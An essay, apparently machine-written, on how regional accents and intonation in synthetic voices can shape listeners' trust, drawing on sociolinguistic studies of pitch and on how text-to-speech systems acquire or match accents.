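# Group Markers in Synthetic Voices: Their Effect on Trust, and What Disclosure or Limits Would Need to Do

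## Social cues in voices and why synthetic speech raises the question

Listeners can tell a stranger's sex, rough age and often home region from a few spoken words. Synthetic voices, which software generates, now come with regional accents and speech styles too, and listeners draw the same sorts of conclusions from them, even though no member of the group the voice suggests is speaking. A company or the user chose the accent, or it came with the recordings from which engineers built the voice. The subject draws on sociolinguistics (the study of how language varies with social life), psychology and the design of voice systems. It matters because people may come to trust a machine for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

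Suppose a woman in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, rings her bank about a card payment she doesn't recognise. An automated agent answers at once, in an accent very like her own. She had expected a menu of options and ten minutes on hold. Instead she relaxes, answers the security questions and agrees to open a savings account with a better rate when the agent mentions it.

The call is invented, but companies already sell the components. PolyAI, a London firm, makes voice agents that answer the phone for businesses, including Metro Bank and UniCredit. In Microsoft's *‘Hold times are for the old times’*, a promotional article from August 2025, a PolyAI vice-president describes fitting each agent's persona to the client's values and its customers' demographics. Callers to a rural Yorkshire pub might hear "a gentle local lilt", while a global bank's callers get professional reassurance. The bank's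 agent could have a regional accent too, so leaving it out is a branding choice. Microsoft adds that some callers never realise they are talking to a machine, but doesn't say how many.

The woman in Barnsley has learned almost nothing about the bank's system from its accent. She may still have concluded, probably without putting it into words, that the speaker is local, is one of her own group, is human, and is honest, or at least wouldn't cheat a neighbour. The first two conclusions have no basis, because the software didn't grow up anywhere and the bank could give it a Glasgow accent by changing a setting. The third is false. Honesty is harder to judge, because the system may well give her accurate information about her card and a fair account of the savings rate. Whether it does depends on how the bank built and tested it and what the bank set it up to sell, and she can't learn any of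 that from the accent.

A human clerk from Barnsley could also lie to her, but the clerk's accent would at least come from having lived somewhere, and it would be hard to fake for eight hours a day. The bank can give its software any accent, and a different one for every caller.

Who picks the voice matters here. In November 2026, Google began adding regional voices to its Gemini assistant in seven language variants, with more than ten voices for UK English alone (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents*). A Gemini user who selects a Scottish voice knows that it belongs to a machine and that they chose it themselves, whereas the woman in Barnsley did not choose a voice.

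Some vendors openly promote synthetic voices to businesses as a way to gain callers' trust. In *The Accent Advantage*, Bijani (2025) tells companies that a familiar regional accent raises customer trust "by up to 45%", and that software can now detect where a caller is and adjust its speech during the call. He founded a company that sells such agents and gives no source for the percentage, so it is worthless as evidence about listeners, but the page does show that firms market accent matching as a way to gain trust. Criminals can buy similar tools, and a fraudulent call could sound the same as an honest one to the person on the phone. InternetUA's *ШІ навчився точно відтворювати місцеві акценти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes researchers' worry that a familiar-sounding voice may make people less cautious towards a supposed bank representative. It advises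 checking through another channel.

### The basic terms

A group marker is a feature of speech that listeners associate with a social group, such as a region, class, ethnicity, gender or subculture. One example is the short vowel in a Yorkshire speaker's "bath". Some markers belong to an accent, which is a way of pronouncing a language, and others to a dialect, which also has its own words and grammar. An agent that pronounces "nothing" with Yorkshire vowels has the accent, and if it says "nowt", it has some of the dialect too.

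Markers can lie in the way a whole phrase is spoken as well as in single sounds or words. Intonation is the pattern of pitch movement over a phrase or sentence, and it can turn "you've moved house" from a statement into a question. Prosody is intonation together with rhythm, loudness, speed and pausing. Both can differ between groups of speakers, so a voice reading standard English may still sound as if it comes from a particular place.

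Linguists use the word indexicality for the way a speech feature points to a social identity or attitude without stating it. This normally involves both a speaker and a listener. Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026), in *The Sound of Silencing*, describe speakers who use a variant that may convey their identification with a group, and listeners who notice it and place the speaker within their own social world. Text-to-speech, the software that turns written text into spoken audio, removes the human speaker. Ross and colleagues point out that listeners still perceive the social meaning, even though there is no human speaker to whom anyone could attribute the expression of an identity.

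In everyday use, trust is a willingness to rely on someone. Researchers tend to add a condition about risk. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) define trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable" where one cannot monitor the other party. They separate subjective trust, such as rating a partner as reliable, from behavioural trust, such as depending on that partner under uncertainty. The two can differ, since many people would rate a voice as trustworthy on a questionnaire but still not open a savings account on its recommendation. Neither measure shows that the trust is warranted, meaning based on evidence of the speaker's or system's actual reliability.

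### Computers as social actors

*Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), a talk from Stanford University that gave the theory its name, summarised laboratory experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". It is the best-known reply to the objection that nobody would take a bank's software for a neighbour, especially if they knew it was software.

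Its most famous experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught each participant some facts about American culture, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the tutor on that machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 for the others, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. The computer had no voice or picture, and its text avoided even the word "I". Each condition had only ten people.

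Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, concluded from this line of work that media equal real life, for everyone and often, and that "thinking will not make it go away". Their explanation was that human brains evolved when only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so anything that produces similar cues triggers the same automatic response. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, described this process as mindless and reported that people apply gender stereotypes to computers and identify ethnically with computer agents. Ethnic identification is the closest of these effects to the example of the accent on the bank's phone line.

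If this is right, the woman in Barnsley might know that she is talking to a machine and still respond to it as she would to someone local. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can engage people socially even when they don't perceive it as human, and gives the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. People also form impressions of one another from limited cues and sort one another into social categories. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), this habit can carry over to conversational machines and influence trust in them.

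Still, the Stanford work doesn't show that any sign of shared membership is enough to influence people. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchanged views with a computer, and then ranked the items again. The experimenters told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer". Separately, they told half that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. The computer gave the same information in every condition.

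Expecting a shared evaluation had a marked effect on students, who saw the computer as more similar to themselves, thought its information better and moved their rankings closer to its own. The team label had no detectable effect. Nass and colleagues suggested that a label may work only when it leads people to feel that they depend on each other. The null result may not apply to accents, because people have a lifetime of associations with an accent and far fewer with a team colour assigned by an experimenter. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people will think a voice is on their side because it sounds like them.

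*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023; CASA stands for "computers are social actors") repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants and no longer found the effect, with an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that the effect holds only for technology that is still new to people, which would imply that it will fade for today's talking machines too. She reasonably cautions that participants in 2022 may have assumed the two computers shared data and so been polite to both, and that politeness is only one of the social habits the theory covers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, since they are new and give far more advanced social cues than a desktop computer did.

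In the broadest check on the theory, Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies comparing people's responses to a human partner and to an artificial one that performed equally well. People behaved less generously towards the artificial partners and found them less likeable and less competent. Trust was generally comparable, though the evidence for this was strong when trust was measured by behaviour and ambiguous when it was measured by ratings. "Media equal real life" is therefore too strong as a general law, but it holds better for trust than for generosity or liking, which is more worrying for a bank's customers than the reverse would be. Because the studies compare machines with people, they don't show what an accent adds.

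### A voice always sounds like somebody

*Will AI shape the way we speak?*, a position paper by Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), states the concern about group markers in synthetic speech most directly. It starts by contrasting speech with writing. Word choice and grammar can reveal a writer's age or background, especially in informal text, but in speech the voice itself conveys such traits "unavoidably", whatever the words are. A chatbot that gains a voice therefore gains an apparent social identity, even if nobody designed one.

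If they are right that voices "unavoidably" carry group markers, a bank cannot avoid them by choosing a neutral voice, and no one could obey a rule that banned them. A voice that sounds neutral to its designers will usually sound like the group whose speech is treated as standard, and Székely and colleagues worry that default voices will reinforce that group's dominance.

Their main argument, though, is that AI may change how people themselves speak. In conversation, people drift towards each other in pitch, speed and wording, which is known as entrainment, and they do this with machines as well. Among humans, these short-term adjustments can become lasting habits and even lead to language change. Television offers a partial precedent, since researchers have linked some London features in Glaswegian speech to viewers' involvement with the soap opera *EastEnders*, even though viewers could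 not converse with it. Companies, political movements and other organisations could therefore design voices with chosen accents or styles to nudge users towards speaking like followers of a brand or cause. Székely and colleagues call this a possible route to shaping public perception and social identity.

That route differs from the one in the Barnsley call, where the woman's own speech need not change. They also don't claim to have shown that it works. They accept that people adjust to a machine during a conversation, but say nobody knows whether the adjustment lasts after it ends, and they describe the extent of the wider social effects as "unexplored". The paper strongly supports the claim that synthetic voices carry social identity and that organisations have a motive to exploit this, but it offers little evidence on whether a local accent makes anyone trust a bank.

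### From marker to action

The accent could have affected the woman in Barnsley only if several things happened in order. The voice had to carry a marker, in this case the accent. She had to infer something from it, perhaps only that the speaker was local, perhaps also that it was human and honest. That inference had to raise her trust, and the trust had to lead her to open the account. Any of these steps can fail. She might not have noticed the accent, or might have thought it a gimmick. She might have liked the voice and still kept her money where it was.

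Evidence about one step is therefore weak evidence about the next. A study in which listeners place a synthetic voice in Yorkshire shows that they infer a regional origin from it, but not that they trust it. If they also rate the voice as trustworthy, the study still does not show that they would act on that trust, for example when choosing a savings account.

Remedies also act at different steps. An AI-status disclosure, which tells people that they are hearing or talking to a machine, corrects the belief that the speaker is human. The sense of a local, friendly presence might remain, as the Stanford theory would predict. A marker disclosure also tells people that someone invented or chose the voice's apparent identity, or matched it to them, and why. The bank's agent would have to say, in effect, that it has a Yorkshire accent because the caller does. A limit acts earlier, on the marker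 itself. For instance, a rule might forbid a bank to match its agent's accent to the caller's whenever the agent has something to sell.

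## How intonation marks membership of a group

Intonation, like vowels, can indicate which group a speaker belongs to. If a Liverpudlian and a Londoner both read out "They are drawing the library", the Liverpudlian's pitch will probably rise at the end while the Londoner's falls. Linguists have measured such differences in several groups, but they have had more trouble showing that listeners can recognise a group by intonation alone.

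### Pitch, semitones and ToBI

When a speaker makes a voiced sound, such as a vowel, "m" or "l", the vocal folds open and close many times a second. The rate, measured in cycles per second or hertz (Hz), is the fundamental frequency of the voice, which listeners hear as pitch. Other sounds have no fundamental frequency, so intonation researchers ask people to read sentences made up of voiced sounds, such as "Are you growing limes or lemons?"

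Hertz are awkward for comparing voices, because the ear responds to the ratio between two frequencies more than to the difference. Researchers therefore often convert to semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano. The distance from a frequency f1 to a frequency f2 is:

semitones = 12 × log2(f2 / f1)

A high voice and a low voice can share a contour, the shape that pitch traces over a phrase. If a woman's pitch rises from 200 to 300 Hz at the end of a sentence and a man's rises from 100 to 150 Hz, hers rises by 100 Hz and his by 50. But the ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so both rise by about 7 semitones, the interval between the first "twinkle" and the second in the nursery rhyme.

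To count contours, researchers have to write them down, and many use ToBI (Tones and Break Indices), a notation devised for American English that reduces the pitch curve to a few high (H) and low (L) points. A pitch accent, marked with a star, is a pitch movement or target that makes a stressed syllable prominent. The phrase ends with a phrase accent, marked with a hyphen, and a boundary tone, marked with a percent sign.

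| Label | What the pitch does |
|---|---|
| H* | is high on the stressed syllable |
| L* | is low on the stressed syllable |
| L+H* | climbs from low to high on the stressed syllable |
| L-L% | drops after the last accent and ends low |
| L-H% | starts low after the last accent and ends higher |
| H-H% | stays high after the last accent and climbs further |

An ordinary English statement often ends with a fall, labelled H* L-L%. The most important label below is L+H*, which tends to signal a contrast in mainstream American English. Holliday (2021), in *Perception in Black and White*, gives the example of someone who hears "Jamal hugged Jim", knows it is wrong, and answers "Jamal hugged LUKE". Linguists call this narrow focus because the speaker singles out one word. If the speaker singles out no word, the sentence has broad focus, and linguists would not expect a mainstream speaker to use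 L+H* in it.

ToBI labels can hide differences between dialects. A version adapted for Glasgow English uses H-L% for a fall, while the American original uses it for a level ending. *American English pitch accents in variation* (Burdin, Holliday and Reed, 2022) studied 30 speakers of three American varieties and found that the varieties differed in how often speakers used H* and L+H* and in how they pronounced them. The labels alone may miss the differences in pronunciation, so careful studies also measure the height, steepness and timing of each rise.

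### Rises in northern British cities

In Liverpool, Belfast, Glasgow, Newcastle and Birmingham, a rise in pitch is a traditional way to end a plain statement. In *Studying intonation in varieties of English*, Nance, Kirkham and Groarke recorded nine Liverpudlians in their early twenties reading set sentences. Of 139 statements, 87 (63%) ended in a slow upward drift from the last stressed syllable, written L* L-H%. The movements were small, with some speakers' high and low points only one or two semitones apart, compared with seven in the example above.

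For questions worded like statements, such as "He's running the relay?", the same speakers' most common tune was different. It rose and then fell almost to the bottom of the speaker's range, and they used it in 31 of 72 cases. A southerner who heard only the endings might well mistake these speakers' statements for questions and their questions for statements.

Belfast's rises have a different shape, in which the pitch jumps up and then stays level. Jespersen's *All Rise?* cites a set of recordings from 1996 in which 83.3% of Belfast statements rose and 4.2% fell. These large differences from southern English make the northern rise the strongest marker in this section, but a rising statement would at best suggest one of several cities.

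### Uptalk

Newspapers complain about a different rise, which linguists call the high rising terminal and most other people call uptalk. It comes at the end of a statement that would ordinarily fall in pitch in the speaker's variety. In early descriptions from Australia, it started high and climbed by about 40%, or just under 6 semitones by the formula. A Liverpool rise starts low and stays within a narrow range, whereas uptalk continues towards the top of the speaker's usual pitch range.

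Levon (2018), in *Same difference*, examined uptalk in about 15 hours of conversation among 71 London students and graduates aged 18 to 25. A member of each friendship group recorded the conversation at home on a phone, so the talk was about as natural as recorded speech gets. Of 10,535 statement phrases, 993 (9.4%) had rising intonation. White men used it in 18.9% of their phrases and white women in 10.5%, which fits poorly with the stereotype that uptalk belongs to young women. Black and Asian Londoners averaged about 5%, and their use varied so much from person to person that Levon doubts uptalk is a regular part of either group's English.

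The ethnic pattern is different in New Zealand, where an earlier study by David Britain, cited by Nance and colleagues, found more uptalk among Māori speakers. The same rise can evidently be associated with different groups in different countries, so no single list of what each contour marks would hold everywhere.

### One pitch accent, three American groups

Burdin, Holliday and Reed (2018), in *Rising Above the Standard*, had 30 women read a passage aloud, ten each from Appalachian, Jewish and African American varieties of English. The Appalachian speakers used the rising pitch accent L+H* most, followed by the Jewish speakers and then the African American speakers. All three groups used it at a higher rate than white speakers from the South and the Midland in an earlier dataset. The Appalachian and Jewish women also had higher pitch peaks and steeper rises than the African American women.

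Reed (2016), in *Sounding Appalachian*, compared 25 people from a small town in northeast Tennessee with eight from the Lower South, labelling 100 pitch accents for each speaker. The Appalachians used L+H*, a rising accent, more often and reached the peak sooner after the vowel began. Reed also surveyed how attached each Appalachian speaker felt to the place, which he calls rootedness. The more rooted speakers used more L+H* and had earlier peaks. This correlation could mean that people express their attachment through intonation, or that attached people spend more time with neighbours who talk that way.

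In earlier work on African American English, Holliday studied young men with one Black and one white parent, recorded in Washington, D.C., and eastern Virginia. Those who identified more strongly as Black used more L+H*, and used it even in broad focus, where mainstream speakers would be expected to use H*. Jason McLarty had found a similar preference for L+H* among African Americans in Raleigh, North Carolina, and in old recordings of people born into slavery.

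Jewish English has a well-known rise-fall pitch contour (L+H* L-L%). A speaker listing apples, pears and plums might raise and then lower their pitch on each fruit. In *Variation in list intonation in American Jewish English*, Burdin (2014) found that people who also spoke Yiddish were more likely to use this contour in lists, while those with less exposure to Yiddish used the standard English contour more. She later studied three Yiddish-English bilinguals in a small American community and reported in *New Notes on the Rise-Fall Contour* that the peaks of their English rise-falls were higher at meetings of the local Yiddish club than in one-to-one interviews.

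Mainstream speakers also use L+H* whenever they correct somebody, so it is not exclusive to any of these groups. The groups differ in how often they use it, in which sentences, and with what exact shape. Similarly, English Language Toolkit's *MLE intonation* describes the favourite contour of Multicultural London English, a variety that grew up in London's ethnically mixed districts, as a rise-fall that most kinds of English have but seem to use less. Listeners can infer almost nothing about who is speaking from a single L+H*. They can place a speaker by the vowel in one word, but they need to hear many phrases to notice a preference for a particular pitch accent.

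### How a contour gains social meaning

An intonation feature can be more common in one group without having a social meaning, since people may not notice the difference or care about it. In 2003, the linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein gave an influential account of how such features gain social meaning, which he called orders of indexicality. At the first order, a feature is simply more common in a group. Belfast children, for example, end statements on a rise because the people around them do. At the next order, people have noticed the link and formed ideas about what such speakers are like, so they can use or avoid the feature to evoke those ideas. People can then notice and interpret that use, which creates a further order, and the process has no fixed end.

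Studies that Jespersen reviews found that Belfast speakers use more falls in more formal situations, apparently adjusting towards standard southern English. Speakers who do this are treating the fall as a sign of formality as well as of the south. The two Liverpool women who used the most falls in Nance and colleagues' recordings may have been doing something similar, since the researchers suspect they shifted to a formal style to read from a screen. At a further order, friends might hear a man who uses falls in the pub as putting on airs.

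Holliday's *Intonation and Referee Design Phenomena in the Narrative Speech of Black/Biracial Men* describes five men, each with one Black and one white parent, who answered questions about their racial identity and told stories about the police. In the police stories they avoided intonation associated with African American English, especially L+H* in broad focus. They may not have known they were doing it, but the shift is hard to explain unless they associated the contour with being Black. Five men are enough to show that such a shift happens, but not how common it is.

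Silverstein's orders explain how a feature's meanings build up. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert argued that a feature has several meanings at once. She calls this set of related meanings an indexical field, and the situation can bring out any of them. Her standard example is the crisply released "t" in American English, which can sound educated, careful, prissy or annoyed. Eckert (2012) describes the meaning of such a feature as "underspecified" until the feature appears as part of a whole style.

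*What Does it Mean to be a Computer?* (Keaton, 2025) describes how the linguist Robert Podesva recorded Heath, a gay medical student, in different settings. Heath hardly ever used falsetto, the very high register of the voice, at medical school, but he used it a good deal at social gatherings, where it helped him play the "diva". The party, the company and the rest of Heath's manner gave falsetto that meaning, which it doesn't have by itself. A frightened man may use it too.

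Listeners also interpret uptalk in different ways. A new colleague might say at her first meeting, "I'm Priya? I've just joined the accounts team?" One listener might find her friendly because she seems to be checking that everyone is following and inviting a response. Another might think she is unsure of herself and wants permission to speak. A third, who is sixty, might mainly notice that she is young. Each interpretation has some basis, since speakers do use rises to check understanding and to express doubt, and where uptalk is new, young people tend to adopt it first.

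The London recordings offer some evidence that the difference lies outside the rise itself. White women there used uptalk most when telling stories and least when stating facts, which Levon takes as a way of holding the floor through a long turn. White men used it more on information that was new to their listeners, and he thinks they were emphasising it and looking for solidarity. Yet the rises had the same size, slope and timing whatever their purpose, so listeners who understood the difference must have relied on the speaker, the topic or the point in the conversation. Levon suspects this is because uptalk reached London fairly recently. In California and New Zealand, researchers have found that the shape of the rise does vary with its purpose, so it may sometimes help listeners recognise that purpose.

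Listeners' expectations of a speaker also matter. In *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence is mitigated by salience* (2023), Roche, Asaro and colleagues played American students a woman's voice and a male-sounding voice made by lowering the pitch of a woman's recording. Students who heard one voice of each kind rated the female voice as less confident than the male-sounding one when both used rising intonation. Among students who heard four of each, the gap disappeared. Roche and colleagues conclude that people rely on stereotypes when they have little other information. If so, stereotypes should strongly influence how people judge a single unfamiliar voice on a short call.

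Whether intonation marks a speaker as a member of a group also depends on the listener's background. Burdin (2020), in *The Perception of Macro-rhythm in Jewish English Intonation*, found that people hear a contour as "Jewish" when it alternates regularly between high and low pitch. Jewish listeners needed the most extreme version, a rise-fall with high peaks, while a milder alternation was enough for others. Jewish listeners seem to know that plenty of ordinary speech also rises and falls in pitch. A rough imitation of a group's intonation may therefore convince outsiders more easily than members of the group.

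### What listeners can tell from pitch alone

To isolate what pitch conveys, researchers often use a low-pass filter, which removes all sound above a chosen frequency. This keeps much of the pitch pattern but removes most of what distinguishes one vowel or consonant from another, so the speech sounds like people talking in the next room. Most studies of group identity have asked Americans to judge whether a speaker is Black or white, so listeners who guessed would be right about half the time.

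Holliday reviews the main results, including a 1980 study by Norman Lass and colleagues that used sentences from 20 speakers. Listeners identified the speaker's group correctly 72% of the time with normal recordings, 60% with only the sound below 255 Hz, and 69% with only the sound above 255 Hz, which keeps the vowels and weakens the pitch. Accuracy thus fell by 3 points when most of the pitch information was removed, and by 12 when nearly everything else was. The test was somewhat biased against intonation, because a woman's voice can easily go above 255 Hz, as in the rise to 300 Hz worked out earlier, and the filter that kept only the low sound would then cut off the top of the tune.

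Erik Thomas and Jeffrey Reaser (2004) set their filter higher, at 330 Hz, and tested 117 listeners on speakers from North Carolina. Accuracy fell close to chance, so intonation alone helped these listeners very little. When Thomas and Reaser instead flattened every voice to a monotone and left the vowels and consonants unchanged, listeners remained highly accurate.

The most favourable result for intonation comes from Christina Foreman (2000), whose listeners were more than 80% accurate on filtered speech. But she chose sentences with distinctive intonation, and her filter let through everything up to 900 Hz, which includes useful information about vowels. Her study suggests that distinctive intonation helps, but it can't show that intonation is enough on its own.

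Holliday's own experiment tested the narrower question of whether L+H* makes a voice sound Black. She took short phrases from six of the men with one Black and one white parent, so answers could not simply be scored as right or wrong. Each phrase had either two H* accents or two L+H* accents, and all ended in a fall. Forty-five listeners heard 48 clips filtered at 400 Hz and then the same clips unfiltered, and chose "Black" or "White" for each.

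In the filtered clips, L+H* made listeners more likely to answer "Black", but only in broad focus, where mainstream speakers are least expected to use it. In the unfiltered clips, L+H* made that answer less likely. Holliday attributes this to listeners relying more on vowels and consonants once they could hear them. That explains why pitch would have a weaker effect, but not obviously why it would have the opposite one. The wording of the phrases may instead have caused the reversal. The clips came from natural conversation, so the L+H* phrases had different words from the H* phrases ("and it was a union job" against "of thirty-one years", for example), and some words may show a speaker's accent more than others. With so few phrases, her analysis could not fully separate the effect of the contour from that of the wording.

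The filtered result still suggests that a pitch accent can shift a listener's guess about race when there is little else to hear. But the experimenter gave listeners only two options, and placing a voice in one region out of dozens would be much harder. On the other hand, the clips averaged between six and seven syllables, and a preference for L+H* shows up only over many phrases. Somebody who listened for ten minutes might learn more from the intonation than these experiments could detect.

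### Intonation as one marker among several

Outside the laboratory, people hear pitch together with other features of speech. A Liverpool rise normally comes with Liverpool vowels and consonants, and often with local words. Listeners can use whichever of these features is clearest, and the filtering experiments suggest that vowels and consonants usually are.

Much of the research on accents, including research on whether a shared accent increases trust, uses the matched-guise experiment, in which listeners rate recordings that differ only in the speech feature under study. Often that feature is a whole accent, and the same actor reads a passage in two accents. If listeners find the Yorkshire version more honest than the standard one, the result applies to the Yorkshire accent as a whole and doesn't show whether intonation contributed. The vowels alone might explain the difference. The actor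 may not have changed the intonation, or may have changed it badly, and few listeners would be able to say so.

To attribute an effect to intonation, an experimenter has to change only the pitch and keep the words, vowels and voice the same, which software makes fairly easy. Jespersen took five short phrases read by one young Belfast man and resynthesised them with various falls and rises, changing the shape and height of each by set numbers of semitones. Twenty Belfast listeners judged whether each was a statement or a question. They were more likely to hear a question when the pitch climbed steadily than when it jumped to a plateau. Listeners under 22 seemed to draw this distinction less sharply, perhaps because uptalk has begun to reach the city, but the age difference is tentative because the study had only nine young listeners and eleven older ones.

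Her listeners judged what the speaker meant, not whether he belonged to their group or whether they would trust him. To test those questions with the same method, an experimenter could give one voice Belfast vowels with southern falls, then southern vowels with Belfast rises, and ask the same listeners where the speaker came from and how far they would rely on him. Without such a comparison, a finding that people trust a local accent is little evidence of whether local intonation alone would earn that trust.

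## How synthetic voices come to carry group markers

A synthetic voice can get a Yorkshire accent from the recordings used to build it, from a developer who asks for one, from a short sample of a Yorkshire speaker, or from the way the caller talks. Sometimes nobody chose the accent. Some voices sold as Australian, however, haven't sounded Australian to Australians, and software that copies a person's voice may weaken their accent.

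### From text to sound

Many automated phone agents are chains of separate programs. One turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. The language model chooses the words, so any dialect words must come from it. When the text-to-speech software reads "Your last payment went through," it adds only the pronunciation, the intonation and the voice.

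*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM text-to-speech software that uses a common design. A text-processing program first converts written text into a sequence of speech sounds. For example, it could give "last" the short vowel of "cat", as many Yorkshire speakers do, or the long vowel of "father", as most Londoners do.

An acoustic model then predicts how those sounds should be spoken. One part predicts pitch, duration and loudness for each word and for the whole utterance, which gives the sentence its pitch contour. Another sets the length of each sound. A third predicts the spectrum, meaning how strong the voice is at each frequency from moment to moment. The spectrum determines exactly how the vowels sound and much of the voice quality, the breathiness or roughness that makes two people sound different even when they say the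 same thing in the same accent. Finally, a program called a vocoder turns the spectrum into a sound wave. IBM trained its vocoder only on recordings of the woman whose voice it was copying, so the vocoder adds to the likeness, but it mostly reproduces the contour and vowels it receives.

Pronunciation is hard to separate from the rest of a voice in practice, although an engineer could in principle change only the vowels. In *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis*, Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote pronunciation rules for American and British English, such as whether a speaker sounds the "r" in "car". They combined the rules with speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that specify whose voice the software should produce. The combination gave more authentic accents than embeddings alone, but the embeddings sometimes weakened or overrode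 the rules. An embedding made from an American's recordings evidently captures some of her pronunciation along with her voice.

Many newer systems have no separate modules for pitch and spectrum. A program called a neural codec compresses speech into a string of audio tokens, each representing a brief snippet of sound. A language model learns to produce such strings, much as a chatbot produces words, and the codec turns them back into sound. *CrossAccent-TTS* (2026) describes models of this kind that take the text, the speaker's identity and the accent as inputs. Pitch contour, vowels and voice quality usually emerge together as the model generates the tokens, so an engineer can't locate the accent in a single component.

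Speech-to-speech models replace the whole chain. OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT-Live* (July 2026) that its earlier voice models had to wait for the user to stop speaking, whereas GPT-Live processes the conversation continuously. The developer version, which OpenAI presented that September in *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, uses a single model for incoming and outgoing audio.

This difference matters for group markers because a chain normally discards the caller's accent at the first step. The transcript "I don't recognise this payment" looks the same whether the caller comes from Barnsley or Brighton, and the software that reads out the reply receives only text. A developer who wanted the agent to match the caller's accent would have to add a program that detects accents. A speech-to-speech model receives the accent with the words and could respond to it without such a program.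 Chains are still in use, and Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the developer guide to its Gemini 3.8 speech models, recommends the cheaper of the two models for them. The caller in Barnsley would have no way of knowing which kind of system had answered.

### Markers that come with the recordings

Engineers can build an accent into a voice without meaning to, because the software learns to speak from the recordings they give it. Most speakers of English learned it as a second language. Yet *Accent Vector* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current text-to-speech systems mainly produce American-accented English because recordings of other accents are scarce.

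Intonation can carry over in the same way, even into another language. In *Realtime Russian voice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer building a Russian phone assistant complains that it speaks with an "English-like melody". The developer tried both long and short written instructions, but neither gave it stable native pronunciation. The most likely cause is that the model learned from far more English than Russian, although a single complaint isn't enough to establish that.

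The people who gathered the recordings come closest to having chosen a synthetic voice's group markers, and they may have used whatever speech was plentiful. A bank that later licenses the voice had no part in that decision and may not notice the accent if it is a standard one.

Ross and colleagues tested which identities appear when a developer doesn't specify one. They used a tool that creates a voice from a written description, made by ElevenLabs, a large commercial provider of synthetic speech. Each description asked only for "a voice that sounds" competent, educated, kind, polite or similar. They used ten adjectives and generated three voices for each. Sixty listeners who had grown up in the United States or Canada each heard ten of the 30 voices and described the speaker's age, gender, race and accent.

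Most listeners heard 26 of the voices as men and 28 as white. Most placed 18 in the United States and 9 in the United Kingdom, and listeners disagreed about the other three. All 15 voices with adjectives suggesting status, such as "competent" and "professional", sounded male to most listeners. All three "kind" voices sounded like women, and all the "polite" and "educated" ones sounded British.

The clips lasted about a second, and some listeners may have answered "white" and "American" because they heard nothing unusual. Three voices per adjective are also too few to show that the system always links politeness with Britain. But an imbalance of 26 to 4 is hard to put down to chance, and it shows how a developer who types "polite" can unknowingly get a voice with a particular nationality because of the training data. Ross and colleagues add that the process can be circular, because once a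 company labels certain voices "professional", anyone who asks its system for a professional voice is likely to get a similar one.

### Choosing or copying a voice

A developer who does want a particular accent can get it in several ways. Google offers 30 featured voices and a library of hundreds more, which developers can filter by language, region, accent, perceived gender and pitch. They can also have the software create a voice from a written description. According to OpenAI's live prompting guide, GPT-Live users can similarly choose a built-in voice or one made from a recording or a description.

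Developers can also give an existing voice a written instruction to use an accent. In its guide to gpt-realtime-2, another speech-to-speech model, OpenAI recommends replacing "Sound Australian" with an instruction to speak English "with a light Australian accent", keep the accent consistent throughout and not exaggerate it. OpenAI acknowledges that such instructions can't fully replace designing the voice. Customers who need a faithful accent may need a custom voice, which OpenAI provides only to approved customers.

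Other companies have been less keen on written accent instructions. When Amazon launched its Nova Sonic speech model in 2025, its cloud business, AWS, told developers to avoid asking for changes of accent or age. Google Cloud invited users of the Gemini 3.1 speech model to describe a specific regional accent, but for the 3.8 models, Google advises against putting a permanent accent change in the style instructions and tells developers to pick or design a regional voice instead. Whether the accent comes from a selected voice or a written instruction, someone has chosen it deliberately, and the voice identifier or the text of the instruction records that choice.

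Cloning, by contrast, can reproduce an accent as a by-product. Modern software can use a short recording to produce new speech that sounds like the same person. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, point out that it can capture the speaker's accent as well as the timbre, or tone quality, of the voice. A firm might clone an employee's voice because customers find her calm, and copy her Welsh accent too. Google requires a recording of the speaker's consent as well as the voice sample, but a speaker who consents may not have considered that callers will think the machine is a person from her part of Wales.

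### Adapting to the caller

A system can also change its speech in response to the user's. Voice matching means choosing or adjusting a synthetic voice so that it resembles the listener or the listener's group. Companies document some kinds of adaptation in detail, but usually not voice matching.

AWS's *Speech-to-Speech (Amazon Nova 2 Sonic)* comes closest to describing a voice that matches the user's accent. It lists an "adaptive speech response" that adjusts delivery to the prosody of the user's speech. Prosody includes intonation, so the feature could affect group markers. AWS doesn't specify which aspects of delivery change, or whether they become more like the user's. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes an option called affective dialog, which developers can switch on to adapt the style of Gemini's responses to the user's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live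 API overview* lists the same option and suggests everyday banking requests as one use of the system. Neither guide presents affective dialog as a way to match accents.

A voice system can adapt to a caller's prosody without imitating it. GeekWire's *Amazon enters real-time AI voice race with Nova Sonic* gives the example of an angry customer who hears a calm, steady voice in return.

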